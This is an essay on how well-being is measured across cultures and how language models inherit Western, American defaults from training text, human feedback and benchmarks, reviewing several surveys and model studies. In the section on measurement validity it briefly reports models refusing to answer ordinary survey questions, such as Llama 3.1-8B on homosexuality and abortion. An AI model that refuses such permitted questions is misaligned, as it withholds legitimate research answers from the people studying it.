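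Cantril's ladder is a single question that asks people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and to say which step they are on. Gallup, an American polling company, puts the question to people around the world every year in its World Poll, and the *World Happiness Report* has ranked countries by the answers since 2012. The question may bring money and rank to mind, though its wording mentions neither. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Nilsson and colleagues in which people answering the question thought mainly about money and social status, and less about matters such as relationships. That research covered only the English version.

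Many surveys use a plainer question instead: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People again answer from 0 to 10. The question is similar to Diener's scale but leaves out any mention of ideals or excellent conditions.

A flourishing scale specifies what a good life contains. The best-known recent one comes from the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and has 12 questions, two for each of six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Only one of the 12 is about life satisfaction, so a satisfied person who sees no purpose in life will score lower than on Diener's scale. One of the two character questions is about the ability to give up some happiness now for more later, which makes patience part of well-being.

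In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) explain that the index covers only individual well-being because cultures probably agree more about that than about the right kind of community or government. They add that the world's religions would find it hard to agree on what spiritual well-being is. This is a sensible way to write a list that most people can accept, but it leaves out some of the matters on which ideas of a good life differ most.

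### Interdependent happiness, balance and peace

In Japan, the psychologists Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida based their Interdependent Happiness Scale on a different idea. Its nine statements are about being happy together with others, being free of worry and disruption, and doing about as well as other people. *COVID-19 lockdown in Italy*, a study that used this scale alongside Diener's, quotes the statement "I believe that I and those around me are happy". Gardiner and colleagues contrast the scale with an American one, the Subjective Happiness Scale, on which people say whether they are more or less happy than their peers. On the Japanese scale, people say whether they are *just as* happy as others, and being happier does not raise their score.

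Gardiner and colleagues gave the American and Japanese scales to 15,368 people, mostly students, in 63 countries. They measured how consistent people's answers were across each scale's questions, on the theory that a coherent idea of happiness produces consistent answers. Both scales averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect consistency. The American scale ranged from 0.90 in Western Europe to 0.72 in Africa, and the Japanese one only from 0.87 in East Asia to 0.81 in Africa. Answers to the American scale were more consistent in countries whose values were more like those of the United States (a correlation of 0.57). The Japanese scale showed no such pattern.

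Gardiner and colleagues conclude that the American idea of happiness is WEIRDer than the Japanese one. But part of the gap in consistency between the two scales may come from how they are written. One of the American scale's four questions is reversed, describing people who are generally not very happy. In Kenya, Vietnam and Pakistan, answers to it were almost unrelated to answers to the other three, and the connection was weak even in the United States. The wording may have confused students whose idea of happiness was no different. The Japanese scale is also longer, which tends to raise this measure of consistency.

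The two scales also agree more than the theories behind them suggest. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the other in every country. The correlation was strong in most countries, including Japan (0.72), but much weaker in Indonesia (0.31) and Uganda (0.36). Both scales were least consistent in Africa, so Gardiner and colleagues suspect that neither fits well there. A study that replaced the American scale with the Japanese one might therefore still measure well-being poorly in Africa.

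Harmony is an ideal outside East Asia too. *Psychometric Qualities Evaluation of the Interdependent Happiness Scale* cites a study by Delle Fave and colleagues in which harmony was prominent in how 2,799 adults in 12 countries defined happiness. The Global Flourishing Study included questions about balance in life and inner peace, separately from the 12-question index. VanderWeele and colleagues report which of 47 indicators each country did best and worst on, relative to the others. Balance was among the best for Egypt and Spain and among the worst for Tanzania. Inner peace was among the best for Hong Kong but among the worst for Spain, so the two questions do not measure the same thing. VanderWeele and colleagues also list 20 indicators on which Japan had the lowest average of any country. The list includes purpose, hope and gratitude, but not balance or inner peace.

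### Whether people want to be as happy as possible

Most of these scales rest on the assumption that a higher score is always better. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, doubt that everyone wants to be as happy as possible. They point to Buddhist teachings that craving causes suffering and that people should free themselves from desire, whereas "satisfaction" comes from Latin words for "enough" and "make". They write that in Islamic tradition, living well has more to do with following the right path, and that happiness can distract from it. In Japan, people may worry that their own happiness will trouble others.

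Religious teachings are weak evidence of what ordinary people want, so Krys and colleagues also analyzed surveys. They combined one of Diener's datasets (7,167 people in 41 countries) with their own (12,819 people in 49 countries). Participants filled in the Satisfaction with Life Scale twice, once for themselves and once as they thought an ideal or perfect person would.

In the newer data, about 97% of participants put the ideal at "a little happy" or higher, but only around 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the maximum themselves but did not want to be happier. In Germany, 86% thought the ideal was at least "very happy". In Bhutan, 81.5% put it lower than that, as did at least 70% in Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan. Across both datasets, people in WEIRDer countries tended to have higher ideals, with a correlation of 0.51 after the researchers adjusted for how satisfied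 people were.

People in some countries avoid the ends of any scale, which could by itself make their ideals look lower. Krys and colleagues reply that extreme answers are more common in less developed countries, which should have raised reported ideals there. Latin America is also a useful comparison because its people are roughly as satisfied as northwestern Europeans but set lower ideals.

The instruction to imagine a perfect person raises a harder problem. Someone in Bhutan may give a lower rating because they think a perfect person would be too modest to claim an excellent life on a questionnaire, not because they think less happiness is enough. The researchers attribute the Western ideal to the Gulf Stream, which they say gave northwestern Europe an easy climate that left people free to pursue happiness. This explanation is much more speculative, and the survey results do not depend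 on it.

Nearly everybody wanted some happiness, but the ideal amount varied by region, which makes happiness rankings harder to interpret. On the nine-point scale, the average ideal was 7.45 in northwestern Europe and 6.51 elsewhere. A population with an average happiness of 6.5 would fall well short of the first ideal and roughly meet the second, but a ranking would put it in the same place either way.

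Life satisfaction scales also assume that the life being rated is an individual's. *Happiness Meanders*, a dataset from 48 countries, includes people's satisfaction with their family's life as well as their own. The researchers suspect that individualistic countries look happiest partly because psychologists have mostly asked about individuals.

### When the same score means different things

Suppose each person in two countries has a true level of satisfaction, *w*, from 0 to 10, and circles the number *a* + *b* × *w*. Here *b* is how much the answer changes for each point of satisfaction, and *a* is a fixed amount that local habits add or subtract. In country A people report their satisfaction exactly, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. In country B people think it rude to boast and mark themselves down by one point, so *a* is −1.

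Suppose countries A and B both average 6 on a life-satisfaction scale, so a ranking would show a tie. People in A report their actual satisfaction, but people in B have a satisfaction of 7 and report 6 out of politeness.

Now add country C, where people stay near the middle of any scale, so that *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.5:

| Country | Formula | True satisfaction behind a score of 6 | New score if true satisfaction rises by 2 |
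|---|---|---|---|
| A | *w* | 6 | 8 |
| B | *w* − 1 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 3 + 0.5*w* | 6 | 7 |

A and C really are equally satisfied at the start, but the same improvement looks half as large in C.

A scale has measurement invariance when its scores mean the same thing in each group. Researchers test for it in stages:

- configural invariance means that the questions form the same clusters in each group;
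- metric invariance means that each question also responds equally strongly to what it measures, as in A and B but not C;
- scalar invariance means that, in addition, people at the same true level give the same answer, which fails between A and B.

Comparing averages fairly requires scalar invariance, which is often the hardest form of measurement invariance to establish. Zhang, Fokkema and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement invariance of the center for epidemiological studies depression scale*, tested a 20-question depression scale on 4,903 Chinese and 1,903 Dutch people aged 55 or over. The questions formed the same four clusters in both countries and were related to them about equally strongly. Full scalar invariance did not hold, and the model fitted acceptably only once they let two questions have a different intercept (*a*) in each country. They concluded that total scores were still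 comparable, but that some individual questions and clusters should be compared with caution.

Translation can change what a question means. White, Fay and colleagues (2022) note in *Communication about distress and well-being* that researchers translated a depression scale for use in northern Uganda, including a statement about being unable to "shake off the blues". A fluent translation of that phrase may not convey the same feeling.

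Statistical tests cannot always separate *a* from *w*. They cannot do so when a survey asks a single question, such as Cantril's ladder, because researchers see only the answer. Asking several questions helps, but if modesty lowers all the answers equally, the result looks the same as lower satisfaction.

### How the choice of measure reorders countries

The Global Flourishing Study put several conceptions of well-being to the same people. Its first wave, mostly from 2023, covered 202,898 people in nationally representative samples from 22 countries and territories. VanderWeele and colleagues published the averages for flourishing in 2025, and Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, published those for the ladder and life satisfaction. The flourishing column here leaves out the two questions about money:

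| Country | Cantril's ladder | Life satisfaction | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 6.97 (5th) | 7.99 (1st) | 8.47 (1st) |
| Sweden | 7.20 (2nd) | 7.09 (9th) | 7.04 (18th) |
| United States | 6.94 (6th) | 6.86 (13th) | 7.18 (15th) |
| Egypt | 5.04 (21st) | 7.69 (3rd) | 7.63 (10th) |
| Nigeria | 5.73 (17th) | 6.51 (16th) | 7.82 (5th) |
| Japan | 5.90 (16th) | 6.03 (19th) | 5.93 (22nd) |

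Sweden is near the top by one measure and near the bottom by another. Lomas and colleagues also reluctantly grouped the countries into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. The WEIRD group scored about a point higher on the ladder (6.80 to 5.81) but almost the same on life satisfaction (7.03 to 7.02). The grouping is debatable, since it counts Brazil, Mexico and South Africa as WEIRD, but national income shows a similar pattern. Its correlation was 0.58 with the ladder and only 0.05 with life satisfaction, although 22 countries are too few to estimate either precisely. Anyone who checks a language model's estimates of well-being against survey data therefore has to say which question the data come from.

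Country rankings also depend on whether the measure includes financial security. When VanderWeele and colleagues included the two financial questions, Sweden rose from 18th to 13th and Argentina fell from 6th to 10th. They take no position on whether financial security is part of well-being or a cause of it.

Middle-income countries do not always rank highest on measures of "flourishing." *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, an analysis of 1.2 million people in 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, used a different composite measure of flourishing and ranked New Zealand, Ireland and Australia highest. In the Global Flourishing Study, Australia ranked 19th of 22 countries when the financial questions were excluded.

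VanderWeele and colleagues warn readers not to treat their lists as rankings, because people may interpret the questions and the scale differently in different languages. Egypt, for example, came 3rd on life satisfaction but 21st on the question just before it, which asked how happy people usually feel. Egyptians may be contented without being cheerful, or the Arabic wording may suggest acceptance of one's lot more than the English does. We can't tell which from the averages alone. The same question can also give different results in different surveys. Hong Kong averaged 6.85 on the ladder in this study and 5.32 in the *World Happiness Report*. Differences in sampling and interviewing may explain that gap, but a gap that wide makes small differences in rank meaningless.

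Japan's low scores are harder to attribute to a habit of choosing numbers near the middle of a scale, because VanderWeele and colleagues found the same pattern in questions with only two possible answers.

### Whether people can simply apply their own standards

Defenders of life satisfaction have a good reply to much of this, because the question does not specify what a good life is. Lomas and colleagues quote a standard definition of life satisfaction as a person's assessment of their quality of life "according to his chosen criteria". A Swede can think about freedom when answering, and an Indonesian about family. In Alexandrova's terms, a question this open seems to involve very little imposition, and certainly less than a list of 12 ingredients does.

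Defenders add that life satisfaction is associated with similar circumstances in many countries. Across the 22 countries, married people rated their satisfaction at 7.12 on average, and separated people at 6.31. People working for an employer averaged 6.89, and unemployed people looking for work averaged 5.97. John Helliwell, an economist and an editor of the *World Happiness Report*, has found with colleagues that the ladder and life satisfaction are related to people's circumstances in very similar ways. Such patterns would be hard to explain if answers mostly reflected language and manners.

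Similar correlates are good evidence that the question measures something real, but they do not show that a 7 in one country equals a 7 in another. In the example above, everyone in country B marked themselves down by one point. This would lower the scores of married and separated people equally, leaving every correlation within B unchanged. Similar correlates therefore support comparisons between people in the same country much better than comparisons between countries.

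The correlates also vary in strength. Employed people scored higher than unemployed people on the flourishing index by 1.50 points in the United States but by only 0.09 in Kenya. In India and Tanzania, single people scored higher than married people. Padgett and colleagues found that life satisfaction tracked the other 11 flourishing questions more closely than the ladder did in all 22 countries. But its average correlation with those questions was 0.72 in Hong Kong, 0.67 in Japan and 0.60 in the United States, compared with 0.27 in Egypt and 0.24 in Kenya. Life satisfaction alone is therefore a much better summary of how people's lives are going in Japan than in Kenya. The differences do not divide simply between the West and everyone else, and some may come from how people use the scale.

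The more freely people choose their own criteria, though, the less a researcher can infer from two equal scores about how similar their lives are. And the question still applies one criterion to everyone, which is how satisfied they are. A Buddhist who has spent years trying to want less may answer 6 and see nothing missing. Using Krys and colleagues' method, a researcher would also ask what answer he considers ideal, and could then distinguish him from someone who is disappointed with a 6.

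## How a Western default gets into a model

### Training text

A model first learns from text, much of it from the web, and researchers disagree about how much of the web is in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports 49.5% of websites for August 2026, whereas OBDILCI's *English@Web* reports about 20% of web pages. OBDILCI, which studies languages on the internet, objects that W3Techs assigns each website a single language, so a multilingual site such as Facebook counts as English. W3Techs also samples only the million most visited sites, which probably favors English further. These criticisms are persuasive, although OBDILCI itself assumes that the amount of content in a language roughly follows its number of users.

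Developers have trained language models on a much larger share of English than the web contains. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, report that English made up about 93% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and about 90% for both Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are several years old. More recently, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training data in 11 languages besides English, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes multilingual collections covering 17 languages. A list of languages does not show how much text there is in each.

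Filtering narrows the text further. Many training sets start from the archive of Common Crawl, an organization that copies web pages in bulk and has acknowledged an "overrepresentation of English-language content". Google's C4 is a filtered selection from that archive, and its English version leans heavily toward Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

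Nayeem and Rafiei looked for a specifically American bias. They compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms, such as words ending in "-ize" and "-ise", and counted them in six training collections. American spellings predominated in all six, from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. Schools and newspapers in India and Nigeria mostly follow British conventions, so the result is a rough sign of how little text comes from such countries. It is rough because an Indian psychiatrist may use American spelling in an American journal, and because British spellings also come from British writers, who are as WEIRD as American ones.

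Many people write nothing online. Atari, Xue and colleagues point out in *Which Humans?* (Harvard, 2023) that people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be able to read and write, to use the internet, or to produce text that AI companies can easily collect. OBDILCI estimates that the share of humanity online rose from 29% in 2011 to 63% in 2024. But the least developed countries remain the least connected, and models also learn from older text, written when fewer people were online.

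Scientific articles add their own bias. In *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, Awad (2025) counted the samples in studies that *Psychological Science*, a leading journal, published in the first three months of 2023. Only 9% came from non-Western countries, about the same as in 2014. In the 2014 group, 84% of studies did not suggest testing the result in another culture. A model trained on such articles learns from many statements about "people" that are based on samples of Americans and Europeans.

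More studies from elsewhere would not necessarily correct this, because researchers outside the West often use Western categories. The team that studied depression in southwestern Madagascar recorded three local syndromes, but its figure of 8% came from a questionnaire based on the DSM. Developers' published breakdowns of their training data are too coarse to show how much of the text on depression follows the DSM. NVIDIA, which makes Nemotron, lists categories as broad as academic texts, legal data and Wikipedia.

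Models now also learn from text that other models produced, which could pass a default from one model to the next. About 10 trillion of the tokens (words or fragments of words) used to train the K2-Horizon models were synthetic, but much of that text consists of solutions to mathematical and programming problems, which contain little about subjects such as grief.

### Human feedback and written principles

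The next stage of training relies partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Suppose a user writes that she has not slept well since her brother died. One answer suggests a therapist, and the other suggests spending the evenings with her aunts. If raters keep choosing the first, the model will tend to recommend therapy to people who never said where they live, even if no rater meant to impose that preference on them.

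Nayeem and Rafiei also examined 21 public datasets for this later stage. American forms made up 76% of the matches overall, and 81% in the data used to teach a model which answers people prefer or consider safe. These figures do not show where the raters come from, since someone in Manila may well write American English. Commercial laboratories also have private data that outsiders cannot count.

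Developers can choose a different mixture of training data. In the fine-tuning data of *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss model, about 34% of the examples are in a multilingual category and another 23% are in a regional one, which includes Romansh and Swiss German. But examples in African languages make up less than 0.2% of the total.

Atari and colleagues add that societies differ over what counts as harmful or offensive, so the people who decide what a model must not write are applying a local standard. Mental health raises especially hard cases. If a widow writes that she hears her dead husband's voice, the model could urge her to see a doctor, ask what such voices mean where she lives, or offer condolences. Clinicians who advise a company on that choice are likely to draw on the manual they trained with. The DSM does not count culturally approved responses as disorders, but this exclusion would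 help only if the clinicians remembered to apply it to users whose culture they do not know.

Some companies also train models on written principles. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) suggests that Anthropic's principles favor individual autonomy and that this helps explain why its Claude models give individualist advice. The paper cites Anthropic's 2025 analysis of 308,000 conversations, in which Claude expressed values in about 35% of exchanges and emphasized personal autonomy. But in Jeripity Venkata's test, described below, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaned just as far toward individualism without Anthropic's training, so the principles may contribute but cannot be the whole explanation.

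### What PsychiatryBench rewards

Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare models. They influence a model's defaults indirectly, when a company keeps the version that scores best or trains the model on similar questions.

*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on psychiatry with 5,188 questions in 11 kinds of task, such as diagnosing a patient, choosing a treatment or planning follow-up. The researchers drew the questions from textbooks and casebooks, including *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, *Stahl's Essential Psychopharmacology* and a book of practice questions on the DSM. They had good reason to use books, because many earlier tests used social media posts, in which people often diagnose themselves. They describe these books as the gold standard for measuring a model's clinical reasoning.

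A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with experts who work within the DSM, but not that it would understand a man in Dhaka who complains of "tension". Fouda and colleagues left cultural and legal matters, among others, out of the benchmark's scope, and they say it would have to be expanded to cover them before anyone based regulation or policy on it. The cultural omission matters even by the DSM's own standard, because its definition of mental disorder has an exclusion for culturally approved responses.

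Most of the team works for a company in Cairo. Professionals outside the West chose the American category themselves, as the Chinese psychiatrists did when they gave up neurasthenia.

### What "Which Humans?" measured

Atari and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to find out which population a model resembles. They used the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults in many countries about topics such as religion, politics, trust, family and happiness. After cleaning the data, they had answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. They put the same questions to a GPT model, collected 1,000 answers to each, and kept 262 items for the comparison.

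The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Even the closest matches were not necessarily close, since the model's answers fell outside the human range on two of the main dimensions of difference.

The paper's headline figure, a correlation of −0.70, took two steps to calculate:

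- For each country, the researchers correlated the model's answers with the national averages across all the questions. A country scored high if the questions that drew high answers from its people also drew high answers from the model.
- They then compared these similarity scores with a published measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 countries.

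The correlation of −0.70 means that the model usually resembled people less the further their culture was from that of the United States, with clear exceptions. A correlation of −1 would mean that similarity fell in a perfectly straight line as distance grew, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Cultural distance accounts statistically for about half of the variation between countries in similarity (0.70 squared is 0.49).

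In one of two psychological tasks, Atari and colleagues queried the model 1,100 times with 20 sets of three things, asking which two in each set go together. Given shampoo, hair and beard, a person may pair hair with beard because they are the same sort of thing, or hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. WEIRD participants more often pair things by category. The model did too, and its answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Almost all the human data came from volunteers on a website, who may not be typical of their countries.

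In the other task, the model had to list ten ways in which "an average person" might complete the sentence "I am…". Most of its answers were personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working. People in less WEIRD societies more often mention their family relations and social roles. This result is the most relevant to a default, because the model described a particular kind of person when asked about people in general.

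None of this directly tested a model's concept of well-being or disorder. The researchers found a similar pattern when they analyzed the happiness questions separately, but those questions were a small part of the survey. They concluded that the bias most likely came from training text written by WEIRD populations, which they summarized as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", but they did not test that explanation.

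### Whether newer models show the same pattern

According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), that study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on many other models.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It used a 36-item questionnaire about morality and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. On both, the models answered more like American than Chinese participants. The Chinese models' answers to the survey questions were slightly less American, but that difference was about a tenth the size of the overall lean toward American answers. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced this lean only a little.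 The lean persisted even though the Chinese government requires domestic models to embody socialist values, but that policy may affect answers about politics more than answers about divorce.

The comparison is complicated by the morality questionnaire, on which the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Chinese participants evidently differed a good deal among themselves, which a national average can hide. All 20 models still leaned toward the Americans considerably more than the Chinese average did.

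The answers may also be too unstable to support conclusions about culture. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of values. They repeated each question and also reworded the instructions in 30 ways, some neutral, some friendly and some combative. For each model and question they calculated

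noise-to-signal ratio = (*s* + *p*) / *c*

where *s* is how much the answer varied when they repeated the same prompt, *p* is how much it varied with the wording, and *c* is how much the models differed from one another. If *s* is 0.4, *p* is 0.8 and *c* is 1, the ratio is 1.2, and the noise is larger than the differences between models.

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio exceeded 1. Changing only the tone moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable under 25 of 29 rewordings. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions. One of them, Llama 3.1-8B, never answered the questions about homosexuality or abortion.

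This is a serious problem for claims that one model is more Western than another. It is less of a problem for the claim that they all lean the same way, because *c* measures only the differences between models, and a bias they all shared would not increase it. The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were all in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries cluster, and they accept that the Western lean is real. However, they asked everything in English, so their result may not hold for other languages.

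### Whom a model answers for when nobody is named

Survey questions such as "How happy are you?" are written for people, so Nguyen and Ahmad told the models they were human beings, sometimes "average" or "typical" ones. Such wording can affect the results. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models were asked to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell among those of Europe's Catholic countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) specified no culture and found that most of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave answers closest to those of the United States.

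Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) ran the most informative test, reported in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviors, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, are in ten situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's ratings, then to rate the same scenarios with no society named.

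When no society was specified, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. In the fourth, the United States came second. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain also ranked near the top. But when Eriksson and colleagues compared the models' unlabeled ratings with people's survey answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. The default was closer to the models' picture of Americans than to Americans' own answers, so it might not fit American users either.

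Naming a society does not fully remove the problem. On average, the four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. Prompts in local languages helped a little. None of the models detected the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

Questionnaires and ratings may also be a poor guide to what a model tells someone who wants help. Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as ones about arranged marriage and caring for parents, framed for users in ten countries. Two other AI models rated the advice from 1 (group-oriented) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local answers to related questions in the World Values Survey. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43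 points more group-oriented than local answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of the Japanese.

These numbers are less reliable than they look, because the two AI judges agreed only moderately and a rating of advice need not match a rescaled survey answer, even if the advice suits the user perfectly. Japan also had the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries. If the models had given everyone the same advice, the gap would have been widest where survey answers were most group-oriented and smallest, or negative, in Japan, so the pattern could have arisen without stereotypes. The one dilemma about mental health concerned stigma, and Jeripity Venkata compared the advice with how important religion is to people in each country. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the advice suited local views of mental illness.

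### Whether training text is the cause

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that models trained on different text have different defaults, as they should if the defaults come from that text. They tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models, trained heavily on Chinese, and all three fell in the same half of the map as the American models. They also tested AceGPT, which its developers had trained further on Arabic, but it could not be placed on the map because it refused to answer a question about national pride.

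Neither case is a clean test, because a model trained heavily on Chinese may also have been trained heavily on English, and extra training in Arabic does not erase what a model learned before. AceGPT's refusal also leaves its position unknown. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) found more variation among five older models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 aligned most closely with WEIRD populations, while Qwen and BLOOM, a deliberately multilingual model, aligned less closely. BLOOM was still closer to people in WEIRD countries than to others. Training text probably matters, but these comparisons cannot separate its effect from that of human feedback, because the models differed in both.

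### Western, educated or affluent

WEIRD combines several traits, and most of this evidence concerns countries. Atari and colleagues (2023) found that the model's similarity to a country's people correlated at 0.85 with national income per person, and also with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation with cultural distance from the United States was −0.70, so a country's wealth predicted the model's similarity to its people at least as well as its cultural closeness to America did. Rich countries also tend to be Western, democratic and well schooled, so we can't tell from these figures which of those traits matters.

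Eriksson and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, which made smaller errors about the norms of more developed societies. But those norms were also less unusual, and people in those societies distinguished more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. After the researchers accounted for both differences, most of the advantage disappeared, and in some analyses all of it did. The models may have done better on more developed societies partly because the norms there were easier to guess.

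To show that a model answers like a country's wealthier citizens, researchers have to compare people within that country, because even a perfect correlation with national wealth would not show this. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models' opinions disproportionately reflected those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. That study used American opinion polls and early models, so it supports the claim of educated and affluent defaults within the United States but leaves open whether the same holds in Nigeria or India.

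Education can also be mistaken for Westernness. Awad notes that highly educated people in non-Western countries resemble Western participants. A model that answered like a university graduate in Lagos might therefore look American on a map of national averages. Surveys can also be skewed towards educated people. Most participants in the survey that Eriksson and colleagues used were university students. When the researchers told GPT-5 to estimate students' answers, its estimates changed noticeably, but their average correlation with the students' real answers across societies rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The new estimates evidently reflected differences between students and other people that were not in the survey.

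## What models get wrong about life satisfaction around the world

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested models' ideas of a good life more directly than surveys of morality and everyday norms do. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, they gave four models descriptions of real people in 64 countries, asked how satisfied each person was with life, and compared each prediction with the person's own answer. They call the work a stress test and do not propose that models replace surveys.

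### How the test worked

The team drew 1,000 respondents per country, 64,000 in all, at random from the World Values Survey's 2017–2022 round. They turned each person's answers to 46 questions into a short profile that left out the person's own life satisfaction score. One profile might describe a Brazilian woman aged 25 to 34 who finished secondary school, works full time, is in good health and rates her freedom in life at 7 out of 10. Each prompt contained a profile, followed by the question "how satisfied is this person with their life nowadays?" and a request for a single number from 0 to 10.

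For comparison, the team used regression, a statistical method that gives each fact about a person a weight and adds up the results. They calculated the weights from 80% of the respondents and predicted the scores of the other 20%. They used both ordinary regression and a variant called Lasso, which drops facts that add little to the prediction.

The main measure of accuracy was mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and answer, ignoring direction:

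mean absolute error = (|*p*₁ − *a*₁| + |*p*₂ − *a*₂| + … + |*pₙ* − *aₙ*|) / *n*

Here *p* is the prediction for a person, *a* is that person's answer, and *n* is the number of people. If a model predicts 7 for three people who answered 8, 7 and 3, it is off by 1, 0 and 4 points, and its mean absolute error is 1.67.

Both regressions had an error of 1.37 points. The models' errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80. The averages and spreads below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025):

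| Source of the scores | Mean absolute error | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | – | 7.01 | 2.28 |
| Regression (both kinds) | 1.37 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 6.93 | 1.27 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 1.57 | 6.95 | 1.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | between 1.57 and 1.80 | 7.34 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.80 | 6.00 | 1.19 |

A rule of thumb for bell-shaped data uses the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary around their average, to estimate that predicting the average score for everyone would produce an error of roughly 1.8. Gemma did hardly better than that, partly because its predictions were one point too low on average.

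Pataranutaporn and colleagues emphasize the 0.43-point gap between Gemma and the regressions, which they compare to the effect of losing a job or marrying. The gap was less than half as large for GPT and LLaMA. The comparison with life events is also loose, because unemployment pushes people's scores in one direction, while prediction errors can be too high or too low and can cancel out in a group's average.

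The two methods also started with different information. The regressions had about 51,000 people's answers to the question they were predicting, while the language models had only what they had learned about satisfaction from their training text. The result shows that a researcher who already has survey answers should use regression. It is weaker evidence about countries where nobody has run a survey, which is why people would want to use a language model there. A more informative test would fit the regression to 63 countries and have it predict satisfaction in the 64th.

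Both methods did worst with people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the group a government would most want to find. The models' errors were especially large for these people.

### Education, income and freedom

The team ran the same regression on people's answers and on each model's predictions to see which facts the models weighted wrongly. If a model correctly captured how each fact relates to life satisfaction, the two sets of weights would match.

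The models predicted the direction of each factor's link to life satisfaction correctly more often than its size. They put too much weight on education and on how important a person considers democracy, and too little on income and perceived freedom (how much choice and control people feel they have over their lives). They correctly predicted lower satisfaction for people who were unemployed or in poor health, but exaggerated the difference.

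Among people with similar incomes, health and family circumstances, extra schooling makes little difference to how satisfied they say they are with their lives. Yet three of the four models, all except Claude, predicted that satisfaction rises steeply with education. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that public discussion treats education as a sign of success, and that the models learned the association from text.

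That would fit the suspicion that the default belongs to educated people, and the extra weight on democracy would fit a Western default. But a model that defaulted to an individualist, Western idea of a good life should give personal freedom too much weight, and all four gave it too little, so Western values alone don't explain the pattern of errors.

The models' predictions about income are clearer evidence that they apply one standard everywhere. Satisfaction rose more steeply with income in the less developed half of the countries than in the more developed half, presumably because extra money matters more to people who have little. All four models predicted nearly the same slope in both halves. They underestimated the importance of income in the less developed countries and overestimated it in the more developed ones.

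### Mexico and the flattening of countries

People in some countries report more satisfaction than their circumstances would suggest. To measure this, the team compared each country with the United States after adjusting for income, health, employment and the other facts in the profiles. A country effect of +1 means that people there answer one point higher than similar Americans.

The real country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0. Mexico, Colombia and Peru were well above the United States, while Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were lowest. Although the profiles named the country, the models' country effects mostly stayed within half a point of zero, and LLaMA's within 0.2.

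A Mexican in Puebla tends to report higher life satisfaction than an American in Ohio with the same job, income, health and family. The models gave the Mexican about the same score as the American, or a slightly lower one.

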